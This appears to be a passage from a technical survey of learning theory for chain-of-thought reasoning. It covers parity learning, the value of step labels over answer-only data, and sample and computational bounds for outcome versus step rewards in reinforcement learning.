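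Pretraining can supply the initial competence even if worked solutions are rare in the data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study this for the task of computing the parity of all d input bits. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a mix of long and short examples. A share q of the examples are long and list the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on up to the answer. The rest are short and give only the answer.

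The model quickly learns the long solutions because each step is easy. It doesn't learn to give correct short answers, for the same reasons that answer-only training fails on parity. It also learns how common each kind is, so when it samples from its learned probabilities, it writes a long, correct solution with probability q, the fraction of training examples that are long. Otherwise it guesses a short answer, which is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore (1 + q)/2, or 62.5% when a quarter of the examples are long.

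Yet the same model is right only half the time under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A long solution starts with the value of the first bit, and a short answer matches that bit half the time. After writing this value, the model continues with probability 2q/(1 + q) and stops with probability (1 − q)/(1 + q). For q = 0.25, these are 40% and 60%, so greedy decoding stops after one token and gives the first bit as the answer. It produces long solutions only when q is above one third. Experiments with transformers showed the same threshold. For 50 bits and q = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after more than 10 million training examples.

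Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, and greedy accuracy rose to 100% after a small number of further examples. The typical response grew from 1 token to 50. One of the two rewards they used checks only the final answer. The other checks the whole response but also accepts a short one if the answer is right. Neither favours long responses as such.

Responses get longer because long ones succeed more often. Long solutions are nearly always right, while short guesses are right half the time. If the model trains only on its successful responses, it loses half of the short ones and keeps the long ones, so the odds of a long response double:

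q/(1 − q) → 2q/(1 − q).

A share of 25% becomes 40% after one round, which is above the threshold of one third. A share of 1% takes six rounds to pass it. For parity, the advantage of long solutions is that a model can learn them. Transformers don't need the extra length to represent the function, since even a shallow one can compute it in a single step.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simpler model made of a series of linear predictors, much like the one Malach analysed earlier. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together take polynomial time as long as the share of long solutions is not exponentially small in d. The proof uses the reward that checks the whole response, so it doesn't cover final-answer rewards alone. In the experiments, the final-answer reward usually worked as well, but it made training unstable when the model sampled very random responses and trained only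 on the successful ones.

Reinforcement learning failed when pretraining had not yet taught the steps. If reinforcement learning began too early, responses grew longer but the model sometimes failed to generalize. Similarly, small transformers trained from scratch to multiply 7-digit numbers, with worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, never learned the procedure in pretraining, and reinforcement learning didn't improve their accuracy. With 5-digit numbers and worked solutions in 25% of the examples, greedy accuracy rose from almost zero during pretraining to a high level soon after reinforcement learning began.

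In a test on school-level word problems, Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, first trained on data in which only 5% of examples included a worked solution. It stayed less accurate than a model that had seen worked solutions for every problem, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. It then improved further and produced responses unlike those in the training examples, which Tsilivis and colleagues attribute to Llama's original pretraining.

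In the parity study, the model sees the correct steps during pretraining, and the outcome rewards make it use them more often. This is consistent with the proofs that answer-only training fails and with general lower bounds on what a learner can discover by exploring from a base model. It also requires far fewer step labels, since a small share of worked solutions can be enough.

### Wrong and wasteful solutions that earn rewards

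A model can also earn outcome rewards without finding the intended steps. In the two-chain task, for example, it could move mostly backward, sometimes forward and almost never to the other chain. It would eventually reach the right end, but only after wandering along the correct chain for a very long time. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that such a model's success rate can be arbitrarily close to 100% while its attempts are arbitrarily long.

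Their positive theorem rules out this result for a base model that is more likely to take forward steps and sometimes switches chains, because training then makes nearly every step a forward step. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that already tends to take the wasteful route. In the experiments, training usually led to efficient solutions. The small transformers took the direct route in 94.2% of test problems with 12-point chains. For Qwen, the researchers used a version of the equation task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. A language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back from the requested variable and then calculating the values in order.

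Training can also settle on a solution that is wrong half the time. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts 1 1 for either prompt, and 2 2 only when the prompt is 1. Always writing 1 1 therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 2 2 succeeds half the time.

Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability p at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is 2 and the prompt was 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The task-advantage ratio of the correct first digit is therefore

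ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 only if p is above one third. From p = 0.4, training leads to the perfect solution. From p = 0.3, the ratio is 0.86, so each update makes the correct digit less likely, which lowers the ratio further. The model ends up always writing 2 2. Its success rate rises from 33.5% to 50% along the way, so the reward improves while the model unlearns the correct solution.

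## Whether the gap lies in data or in computation

Jia and colleagues' theorem on outcome rewards concerns the number of examples needed, while the gradient lower bound for parity concerns the number of updates. Both results can hold for the same problem, and the running example shows how much the two numbers can differ.

### How little data parity needs

Identifying one of the 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> subsets in the 64-bit problem takes at least 61 yes-or-no answers. After 71 random answer-only examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits them all is below one in a thousand.

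Gaussian elimination finds the subset from almost as few examples. It works because adding two examples bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives another correct example. In the 8-bit problem, 10110010 has the answer 1 and 10100010 has the answer 0. The inputs add up to 00010000 and the answers to 1, so position 4 must belong to the subset.

Two random 64-bit strings almost never differ in just one position, but larger groups of examples can add up to a string with a single 1. Gaussian elimination finds such a group for every position once 64 of the inputs are independent, meaning none is a sum of others. With random inputs, this takes 65.6 examples on average, and 74 are enough with probability above 99.9%. The calculation takes roughly 64³, or 260,000, elementary operations.

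Step labels only modestly reduce the data needed. A learner that tests every pair of earlier entries needs 27 worked examples to reach the same confidence as with 71 or 74 answer-only examples. The exponential advantage that Wies and colleagues proved for step labels therefore comes from the limits of gradient training. Those limits also apply to most other methods. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, only a few known algorithms have no counterpart in the statistical query model, including variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

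### Noise removes the shortcut

If each recorded answer is wrong with probability 25%, the data still determine the subset. The right subset agrees with about 75% of the answers and any wrong subset with about 50%, so roughly 710 examples are enough to identify the right one with 99.9% confidence.

But sums of examples are no longer reliable. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, point out that the sum of s such answers is wrong with probability

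1/2 − (1/2)<sup>s+1</sup>.

The sum of two answers is wrong 37.5% of the time, and the sum of eight is wrong 49.8% of the time. Gaussian elimination typically adds up about half of the examples, or 32 in the running problem, so its sum is right only 0.00000001 percentage points more often than a coin flip.

*On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) describes the change from noiseless to noisy parity as a "striking phase transition", from an easy problem to one that seems intractable. Most researchers believe no efficient algorithm exists for noisy parity. Blum and colleagues' method looks for smaller groups of examples with the required sum, so that less noise builds up. For n bits, its running time is 2<sup>O(n/log n)</sup>, which is only slightly better than exponential.

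At 64 bits, a computer can still overcome the noise by brute force. A random batch of 64 examples contains no wrong answers about once in 100 million tries, so it can run Gaussian elimination on batch after batch until a result fits the rest of the data. With 256 bits, a batch with no wrong answers occurs about once in 10<sup>32</sup> tries.

Step labels keep the noisy problem easy. If each label in the chain is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others, the parity of the correct pair still has a correlation of at least 1/8 with the label it produces, while wrong pairs have none. Testing each candidate pair on about 10,000 worked examples is enough to find all 31 correct pairs. Noise therefore extends the need for step labels from restricted methods, such as gradient descent, to every known efficient algorithm.

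### One rule applied many times

Parity is a special case because of its algebra. Joshi and colleagues ask the same question about arbitrary next-token rules. Their model applies the same rule f, from a class F, at each of the T steps, so the amount to learn need not grow with the length of the chain. It does grow in Malach's model, which has a separate rule for each position.

If F is finite, the number of examples that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

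(2/ε) · (log |F| + log(1/δ)),

where |F| is the number of rules. This holds for answer-only examples as well as step labels, and T does not appear in it. The reason is simple: each rule yields exactly one function from inputs to final answers, so applying the rules more often never creates more candidates.

Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, show how strong this result is. A Turing machine follows a table that specifies what to do for each combination of internal state and symbol read. A machine with 10 states and three symbols has 30 combinations, and Joshi and colleagues allow 60 possible actions for each, so there are 60<sup>30</sup> machines. By the formula, about 2,500 answer-only examples are enough for a learner to predict the machine's output with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence, whether the machine runs for a hundred steps or a million. But no one knows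 how to find a suitable machine efficiently from answers alone. If step labels record each state, symbol and movement, the learner can read the table from them, and Joshi and colleagues prove that learning then takes polynomial time.

For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces log |F|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label with every possible combination of 0s and 1s. Linear threshold rules on k bits, for example, have VC dimension k + 1. Joshi and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d · T with answers only, and to d · log T with step labels.

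The difference comes from how many strings the learner has to consider. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label N strings in at most (eN/d)<sup>d</sup> ways. With m worked examples of T steps each, the learner sees every string to which the rule was applied, so N is m · T. With answers only, it doesn't see the intermediate strings, and each input might have led to any of up to 2<sup>T</sup> of them, so N is m · 2<sup>T</sup>. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the number of labelings. For d = 10 and 1,000 examples of 1,000 steps each, the base-2 logarithm is about 180 with the steps and about 10,000 without them.

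The gap in computing time is much larger. Joshi and colleagues show this for a rule that repeatedly applies one linear threshold to the last d bits. There are at most 2<sup>O(d²)</sup> such rules, so the number of answer-only examples needed is at most proportional to d², for any number of steps T. With step labels, each chain splits into T ordinary examples, each pairing the text so far with the next bit. Linear programming then finds weights that fit all of them in polynomial time.

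Without step labels, no algorithm can learn these functions in polynomial time, assuming that circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers are hard to learn. This standard assumption follows from the security of encryption methods such as RSA. The result holds even if the learner may output any kind of predictor and only has to beat guessing by some fixed margin. The proof shows that a repeated linear threshold can imitate any such circuit once the input has been suitably recoded, so a fast learner for the repeated rule would also be a fast learner for these circuits.

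The gradient lower bound for parity needs no unproven assumption but applies only to a restricted kind of learner. This theorem applies to every algorithm, so if its assumption is right, no equivalent of Gaussian elimination can exist. However, it is a worst-case result and does not establish how hard the rules and inputs of a typical task are.

### How the amount of data grows with the chain

These upper bounds left it unclear how much the length of the chain really matters. Hanneke and colleagues answer this for binary symbols and any class of finite VC dimension. With step labels, the number of examples needed is at most

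(c/ε) · (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c depends on the class of rules but not on T. So even the logarithm of T was unnecessary.

The proof uses sample compression. The learner splits each chain into T next-token examples, as before. It then fits several rules, each to a small number of chains, and combines them by majority vote. The resulting predictor reproduces all the training chains, but a small group of chains fully determines it. The other chains act as a test that the predictor has passed, so it is likely to do well on new inputs. The size of the group doesn't depend on T, because the learner keeps whole chains instead of individual steps.

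The constant c can be large because it is roughly the VC dimension multiplied by the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger. For linear thresholds, Hanneke and colleagues avoid this factor and get a bound proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which is the best possible up to a constant.

With answers only, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. Let r(T) be any growth rate that never decreases and satisfies r(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub>) ≤ r(T<sub>1</sub>) + r(T<sub>2</sub>). Hanneke and colleagues prove that there is a class of next-token rules for which the VC dimension of the final answers lies between r(T) and 2r(T). The number of answer-only examples needed is proportional to this dimension. The earlier bound of Joshi and colleagues rules out growth faster than linear in T.

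The proof starts with a simple class that reaches the linear limit. Each rule contains a hidden infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and otherwise it outputs 0. The VC dimension of this class is only 1. Suppose that the hidden sequence begins 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 and T is 4:

| Input | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
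| 00 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0000 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The four answers are the fifth to eighth bits of the sequence, which can take any values. Each answer reveals one of these bits and gives no information about the others, but the chain for the last input contains all four.

With T = 1,000 there are 1,000 such inputs. Suppose the unknown bits are random and the training and test inputs are drawn evenly from these 1,000. After 99 answer-only examples, a learner must guess on most new inputs and gets about 45% of them wrong. With step labels, the longest input in the training data reveals the answers for all shorter ones, so the error rate is about 0.5%. In this case the steps do save data, and a learner without them cannot make up the difference with more computing time.

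To get slower growth, Hanneke and colleagues restrict where the hidden sequence may contain ones. The VC dimension of the answers is then the largest number of permitted positions in any stretch of T positions. If only the positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are permitted, it grows as the square root of T, so it is 100 for T = 10,000. If only powers of two are permitted, it is 14, compared with 10,000 when there is no restriction. (The class also includes shifted versions of each pattern, so that the learner doesn't know where the pattern begins.)

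Because so many growth rates are possible, no single measure of a class, comparable to the VC dimension, can both determine whether learning from answers needs less than linear growth and bound that growth. However, Hanneke and colleagues give a condition that guarantees logarithmic growth by limiting how many different chains the rules can produce from the same input.

The assumption of a finite VC dimension is essential. There is a class of infinite VC dimension for which learning the final answer requires no training examples when T is even, but is impossible when T is odd, even from step labels.

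### How much the steps reveal

These bounds treat every class as if its inputs came from the least convenient distribution. In practice, the value of step labels depends on what the steps say. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this value for a given class and distribution of inputs. Let h* be the correct rule and h a wrong one. The information that distinguishes them is

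I(h*, h) = −log P(h gives the same steps and the same answer as h*).

The CoT information I(ε) is the smallest value of this quantity among all rules h whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. It is therefore the value for whichever of these rules is hardest to exclude.

A bad rule fits a single worked example with probability at most e<sup>−I(ε)</sup>, and m independent examples with probability at most e<sup>−m·I(ε)</sup>. Adding this up over all the rules in a finite class H shows that

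(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

worked examples are enough. If d stands for the size term log |H|, the amount of data grows as d/I(ε), whereas the usual bound for answer-only examples grows as d/ε. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, step labels can't increase the amount of data needed as long as the class contains the correct rule.

A small example shows how much the choice of steps matters. The rule contains a secret 10-bit key, and the answer is 1 if the input equals the key and 0 otherwise. Any two different keys give different answers on only 2 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The table shows how many examples the formula guarantees are enough to find the key with 95% confidence if all inputs are equally likely.

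| What the steps contain | CoT information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The number of ones in the input so far | 0.002 | 5,100 |
| A comparison with the key, bit by bit, up to the first mismatch | 0.002 | 5,100 |
| A comparison with the key at all 10 positions | infinite | 1 |

The steps in the first row are the same for every key, so they are useless. In the last row, a single chain reveals the whole key. The steps in the second row resemble a sensible worked solution but barely help the learner rule out a wrong key that differs from the right one only in the last bit. The two keys produce the same chain unless the input matches the first nine bits, which happens on 2 inputs out of 1,024. The learner therefore needs 512 examples on average to tell them apart, compared with 1,024 from answers alone.

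In the 64-bit parity problem, suppose a wrong tree differs from the right one in a single input bit. One of its pairs is then wrong on half of all inputs, and every sub-result above that pair is wrong on the same inputs. The wrong tree therefore reproduces the entire chain half the time, and it gives the right answer equally often. This makes the CoT information log 2, or 0.69, the same as for answers alone. Step labels still reduced the data from 71 examples to 27, because most wrong trees are easier to rule out than this one, but the equal values confirm that parity's exponential gap has another source.

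Altabaa and colleagues tested their prediction on finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string. The intermediate steps were the states the machine visited. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that one worked example would help as much as about 600 answer-only examples in learning the machine without error. In simulations, the ratio was between 100 and 1,000. The steps can distinguish two machines that almost always agree on whether to accept a string, because the machines may still pass through different states. For repeated linear thresholds with 8 weights and 16 steps, the predicted ratio was only 6 and the measured ratio was about 5.

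They also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, the probability is at least δ that some rule with an error of at least ε fits all the data. The dependence on I(ε) is therefore unavoidable, although this bound doesn't include the size of the class.

Step labels can hurt learning if the model cannot reproduce them. Suppose that some rule in the class gives all the right answers, but every rule in it gets the steps wrong on every input. A learner that minimizes errors in the whole chain then scores every rule the same, while a learner that ignores the steps can still find the rule that gives the right answers.

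### Getting the whole chain right

Two results from 2026 set a more demanding goal, in which a single wrong token makes the whole chain count as an error. One might expect this to require more data for longer chains. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves that it doesn't. The number of worked examples needed is at most proportional to

(D + log(1/δ)) / ε,

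where D is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension of the next-token rules, which equals the VC dimension for binary symbols. This is also the cost of learning to predict a single token, so the bound can't be improved in general.

The chain's length doesn't matter here because the same rule produces every token. A rule that often fails somewhere along a new chain would probably also fail somewhere along the training chains, and so be eliminated. Proving this took some work because D can increase when a rule runs for several steps. Li gives an example in which D rises from 2 to at least 3, and therefore uses a related dimension that never increases in this way.

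Li's learner is impractical. For every new prompt, it must build a graph of all the chains that the rules could produce on that prompt and the training prompts. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* replaces it with a much simpler method, which matches the optimal rate for binary symbols. The new learner draws random samples from its training data, fits one rule to each, and chooses every token by majority vote. It needs 11 rules for a chain of 31 tokens and 26 for a chain of a million, at 95% confidence. Most of the rules are right at each step, even if different ones fail at different steps. A single rule that fits all the data can need a factor of log T more examples.

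A guarantee for whole chains also covers the final answer, because the answer is part of the chain, but the reverse doesn't hold. In the 8-bit parity problem, a chain with two wrong sub-results still ended in the right answer, and in the pathological class with even and odd T, the answer can be trivial even though nobody could learn the chain. Reproducing a chain exactly is also an odd goal for tasks such as proving theorems, where many chains are valid.

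### Which results concern which cost

The bounds by Joshi et al., Hanneke et al., Altabaa et al. and Li on the number of examples, and Jia et al.'s theorem on outcome rewards, are statistical. They assume that the learner can find a rule that fits the data, however long the search takes. The gradient lower bound for parity and the hardness theorem for repeated linear thresholds are computational, and they apply even when the data fully determine the answer. The same problem can therefore have a favourable statistical result and an unfavourable computational one, as parity and repeated linear thresholds do.

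Steps can also save data, as the hidden-sequence class and the automata show, but the saving is limited. If a rule of VC dimension d runs for T steps, the number of answer-only examples needed is at most proportional to d · T/ε, up to a factor of log(1/ε). At a fixed accuracy, a gap that grows exponentially with chain length must therefore come from computation. More answers won't close such a gap. The learner needs a better algorithm, if one exists, or information that makes the search easier, such as step labels or a base model that already gets some of the steps right.

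## Whether the coverage conditions hold for language models

The guarantee that Jia and colleagues prove for outcome rewards is useful only if the state-action coverage coefficient C<sub>sa</sub> is reasonably small. It was at most 4 in the 20-step example, where many histories shared each state. A language model that writes one token at a time has no shared states, because its state is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues note, when discussing preference training, that state-action coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage in this case.

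### Coverage when the state is the whole text

If the state in the 20-step example contains all the earlier choices, C<sub>sa</sub> rises from 4 to 2<sup>20</sup>, and the factor in Yuan and colleagues' inequality rises from 59 to about 2.1 million. Treating whole lines as single steps shortens the horizon but doesn't help, because the final text and its probability stay the same.

The theorem still holds for such states, but it is little help in comparing step rewards with outcome rewards. Learning from step rewards requires good coverage too, so in the worst case both kinds of learner need data that grows exponentially with length. On a particular problem, a learner with step rewards may do far better than its worst case, and the theorem doesn't rule out an exponential gap between the two learners. Ren and Xie's task, in which all 20 steps must be right, has such a gap.

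Assuming random choices makes coverage look worse than it is for a pretrained model, which gives some tokens much higher probability than others. If the base model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 99%, a policy that always writes this solution has a coverage coefficient of 152. At 90% per token, the coefficient is 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. So the length of a text matters less than the number of places where the base model is unsure or wrong.

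The coefficient also depends on how many different solutions are correct. Suppose the base model solves a given problem with probability p, and consider a policy that writes only the base model's correct solutions, in the same proportions. Each solution becomes 1/p times as probable, so the coefficient is 1/p. No policy that always succeeds can have a smaller one. If no text becomes more than C times as probable, the correct texts have a total probability of at most C · p. That total must be 1, so C must be at least 1/p. If the base model succeeds once in 50 tries, the smallest possible coefficient on that problem is 50, however long the solutions are.

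### When two texts can count as the same state

Coverage improves if different texts can count as one state. Emadi gives the example of "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5", which have different tokens but the same mathematical content.

The 64-bit parity problem shows how much this can help. Once a model has used a sub-result in the level above, that sub-result is no longer needed, so the state only has to contain the sub-results not yet used. Suppose the data come from a model that writes all 31 sub-results at random, and the policy of interest writes the correct ones.

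| State | C<sub>sa</sub> |
|---|---|
| All sub-results so far | 2.1 billion |
| Waiting sub-results, tree written level by level | 131,072 |
| Waiting sub-results, tree written branch by branch | 64 |

When the model writes level by level, it has computed all 16 parities of pairs but used none of them when it starts the second level. Together with the next action, that makes 17 bits. If it finishes each branch of the tree before it starts the next, it has at most 5 unused sub-results at any time. The two methods take the same steps in different orders.

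Merging two texts is justified only if any given continuation earns the same reward after either text and again leads to texts that count as equal. These conditions plausibly hold when two solutions have both just established that x = 5 and need nothing else from their earlier lines. They fail if a later line refers back to something that only one of the texts contains.

The model that collected the data must also continue both texts in the same way. Otherwise the merged states don't have the Markov property, which the proof by Jia and colleagues depends on. Errors in the fitted rewards could then cancel in every recorded attempt but add up under a policy that pairs one wording with the continuation that usually follows the other.

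A language model conditions on the exact wording of everything it has written, so its continuation may still depend on differences in wording between texts merged into one state. One could test this by paraphrasing the first half of a solution and comparing the model's continuations from the two versions. The learner also needs candidate reward functions that treat merged texts alike. Jia and colleagues mention that these conditions are more natural in robotics, where states need not contain the history.

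### Learners that collect their own data

With a fixed dataset, poor coverage might just mean that the wrong policy collected the data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses its own attempts and sees only their total rewards. Their guarantee depends on the coverability coefficient:

C<sub>cov</sub> = min over μ of max over π, h, s and a of P<sub>π</sub>(s<sub>h</sub> = s, a<sub>h</sub> = a) / μ<sub>h</sub>(s, a).

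Here μ<sub>h</sub> can be any distribution over the states and actions at step h, and π ranges over the policies the learner considers. The coefficient therefore measures how well the best possible dataset would cover those policies. It depends on the environment and the set of policies, but not on the rewards.

In the 20-step example with the parity as state, the best distribution gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, so C<sub>cov</sub> is 4. If the state contains all earlier choices, there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and for each one, some policy always produces it. Any distribution gives at least one sequence a probability of no more than 1/2<sup>20</sup>, so C<sub>cov</sub> is 2<sup>20</sup>. Better data collection therefore can't restore coverage if the learner considers every policy. If it considers only 100 policies, C<sub>cov</sub> is at most 100, because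 an equal mixture of their data gives each sequence at least 1/100 of the probability it has under any one of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that their learner finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of attempts proportional to

C<sub>cov</sub> · d · H³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where d is roughly the number of unknown parameters in the candidate functions. This is only about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm with step rewards needs. The learner requires a set of candidate reward functions and a set of candidate value functions, which estimate the total reward still to come after an action. Both sets must contain the true function. A third set must contain, at least approximately, every function that results from adding a candidate reward to the best candidate value at the next step.

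The algorithm chooses the reward function and value function that together give the highest estimated value at the start, minus a penalty if the rewards don't add up to the recorded totals or the values don't agree with the rewards. It then makes H new attempts. Attempt h follows the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that.

Fitting the rewards first and then the values can fail. Chen and colleagues show this in a two-step problem with one state at each step. The first action makes no difference, and the second is either A or B.

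| Second action | True step rewards | Alternative step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 |
| B | 0.20 + 0.19 = 0.39 | 0 + 0.39 = 0.39 |

A learner that has only chosen B has seen a total of 0.39 every time, which fits both reward functions. If its regression returns the alternative one, B looks better than A, so the learner chooses B again and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. It loses 0.01 on every attempt, however long it runs. Preferring high value estimates doesn't help, because the learner calculates them from the wrong rewards.

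When the learner chooses both functions together, it can still choose the true rewards. They fit the data just as well and give a value of 0.40 instead of 0.39, so the learner eventually tries A. The offline method of Jia and colleagues can fit the rewards separately because a data policy with good coverage has already tried both actions.

For general environments, the algorithm must solve an optimization problem that has no known efficient method. Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for environments where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Text generation has this property because each new token is appended to the existing text. The simpler algorithm needs only the set of value functions, because the reward for a step is then the value of the action minus the best value available at the next state. Its guarantee grows with H⁴ instead of H³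 and still contains a coverability coefficient, which is exponential in the length of the text unless the set of policies is restricted.

### A two-step problem with an exponential gap

Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards can require exponentially more data than step rewards, even with only two steps. The learner first picks a direction a, a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, from a long list. The list contains about 1.5<sup>d/2</sup> directions, no two of them too similar, and one of them is the secret direction v. The second state is the chosen direction itself, and the second action has no effect. The average step rewards depend on the dot product a·v, which is 1 if a equals v and at most 2/3 otherwise:

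first reward = (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − 2/3)) / 3,

second reward = (1 − a·v) / 3.

| a·v | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

The term a·v has opposite signs in the two rewards, so it cancels in the total. Every wrong direction has the same average total of 2/3, so a learner with outcome rewards can only try directions one at a time. For d = 100, there are about 640 million directions.

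With step rewards, the second reward shows how close each attempt came. Since a·v is a linear function of the d unknown coordinates of v, a learner can combine the results from different directions to work out v without having tried it. Known algorithms need on the order of d²/ε² attempts, up to logarithmic factors.

This doesn't contradict the positive result, because coverability is poor here. For each of the 1.5<sup>d/2</sup> first actions, some policy takes it with certainty, so C<sub>cov</sub> is at least 1.5<sup>d/2</sup>, and the upper bound is exponential too. A learner with step rewards can succeed despite poor coverability because each reward gives information about directions it hasn't tried, but adding the two rewards destroys that information.

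The exact cancellation is artificial, and there is no particular reason to expect it in mathematical reasoning. But language models also have exponentially many possible responses. To learn from far fewer attempts than that, a learner needs the score of one response to give information about others. The construction shows that step rewards can provide this information when their sum doesn't.

### How the base model limits exploration

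A learner that starts from a pretrained model doesn't have to search all texts equally. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses what the base model contributes. The paper counts the responses the learner samples from a model separately from those for which the learner requests a reward. The policies it studies multiply the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of a weighted sum of the response's features, and the learner has to find the d weights. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a network.

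The learner maximizes the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy departs from the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this penalty keeps the best policy from making any response more than e<sup>1/β</sup> times as probable as the base model does. The coefficient for whole responses is therefore at most e<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

Foster and colleagues prove that poor coverage need not increase the number of rewards a learner needs, but does increase the computation. If d is large enough compared with 1/β, any learner must either draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of the coverage coefficient and e<sup>1/(2β)</sup>, or ask for rewards on at least an eighth of all possible responses. The proof uses a hard case in which one hidden response has a high reward and the base model rarely writes it. The learner can sample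 until that response turns up, or search through the possible weights, which takes time exponential in d.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of rewards small. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model but collects rewards only for pairs whose difference in features is unlike those of earlier pairs. With d features, only a limited number of pairs can qualify, however many it samples. It then estimates the weights and uses them to choose among further samples from the base model. The number of rewards is polynomial in d and doesn't depend on coverage, while the number of samples is polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

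This division of work between scoring and generation is useful when scoring takes a lot of effort or time, as with human judgment or slow proof checking. It helps less when a program can check an answer with almost no compute, because generating the responses then takes most of the compute. Common methods such as online DPO, which learn from samples of the current model, can also need a number of rewards that grows with the coverage coefficient.

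Foster and colleagues also prove that good coverage of single tokens can be enough, even when coverage of whole responses is poor and only complete responses receive rewards. If the base model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the coefficient is 2 for single tokens and 2<sup>H</sup> for a response of H tokens. Their proof assumes that the learner can restart generation from any partial text, and that the best policy has the same simple form at every token as the policies described above. The second assumption is strong because it means that a few weights determine how promising every partial text is.

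Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, drop this assumption. Each problem has exactly one correct response of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, and the outcome reward is 1 only for that response. Again, only the model's last layer can change. They assume that some setting of its weights scores each correct token at least γ higher than every alternative when the earlier tokens are correct.

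If the base model writes the correct response to a problem with probability α, a variant of policy gradient makes it correct with probability 1 − ε after a number of reward queries proportional to

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

up to logarithmic factors. This is favourable as long as α isn't tiny. But if the base model is no better than random on a problem, α is 1/k<sup>N</sup>.

The average error therefore depends on how α varies between problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, which is roughly the value that α falls below on a fraction ε of problems. Suppose α is 0.1% for 95% of problems and the model is no better than random on the remaining 5%. Reducing the average error to slightly above 5% takes about 1,000/γ² queries, but reducing it below 5% can take about k<sup>N</sup>/γ².

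They prove a matching lower bound for every learner with outcome rewards, not just policy gradient. They contrast this with the theorem of Jia and colleagues and call the barrier computational, because even if outcome data were enough to learn an accurate reward model, the learner might have to query that model exponentially many times before finding a correct response.

With step rewards, the learner can check the text after every token and try alternatives until it finds the right one. The number of queries falls to about (N · k + 1/ε)/γ². For 20 binary tokens, N · k is 40, while k<sup>N</sup> is 1,048,576. The base model only needs a reasonable chance of writing the correct next token after a correct beginning.

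Changing the pretraining method doesn't remove the barrier in the worst case. With up to about 1/(γ²ε) worked examples, any pretraining method can leave a fraction ε of problems on which the model is no better than random. With many more examples, supervised training alone brings the error down to ε, and outcome rewards have little left to improve. This result applies to the hardest distribution of problems, so it doesn't rule out the favourable mixtures of easy and hard problems from the earlier section.

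In an experiment with artificial data, each response had 128 tokens with 32 possible values per token, and the prompts came from 32 groups. After pretraining, the model gave the correct response a probability below 10<sup>−12</sup> for 4 of the groups. With outcome rewards, this probability was still practically zero after 4,000 updates of 1,024 attempts each, while step rewards raised its average over the 4 groups. Outcome rewards worked for groups that started with a higher probability.

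This setting is harsher than most mathematics problems because it requires one exact response. In most mathematics problems, a checker accepts any text with the right final answer, so the chance of success is the total probability of all such texts, which can be far higher than the probability of any one of them. The step rewards in this setting are also perfect, unlike real ones.

### How far back a final result is informative

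Emadi argues that outcome rewards also fail when later steps partly erase the difference between a good and a bad early step, because the outcome then contains less and less information about the early step. In this model, the signal shrinks by a factor η at each step, so the number of attempts needed to detect an early step's effect grows as 1/η<sup>m</sup>, where m is the number of steps between it and the end. The critical horizon is the distance from the end beyond which a given dataset is too small to detect the effect.

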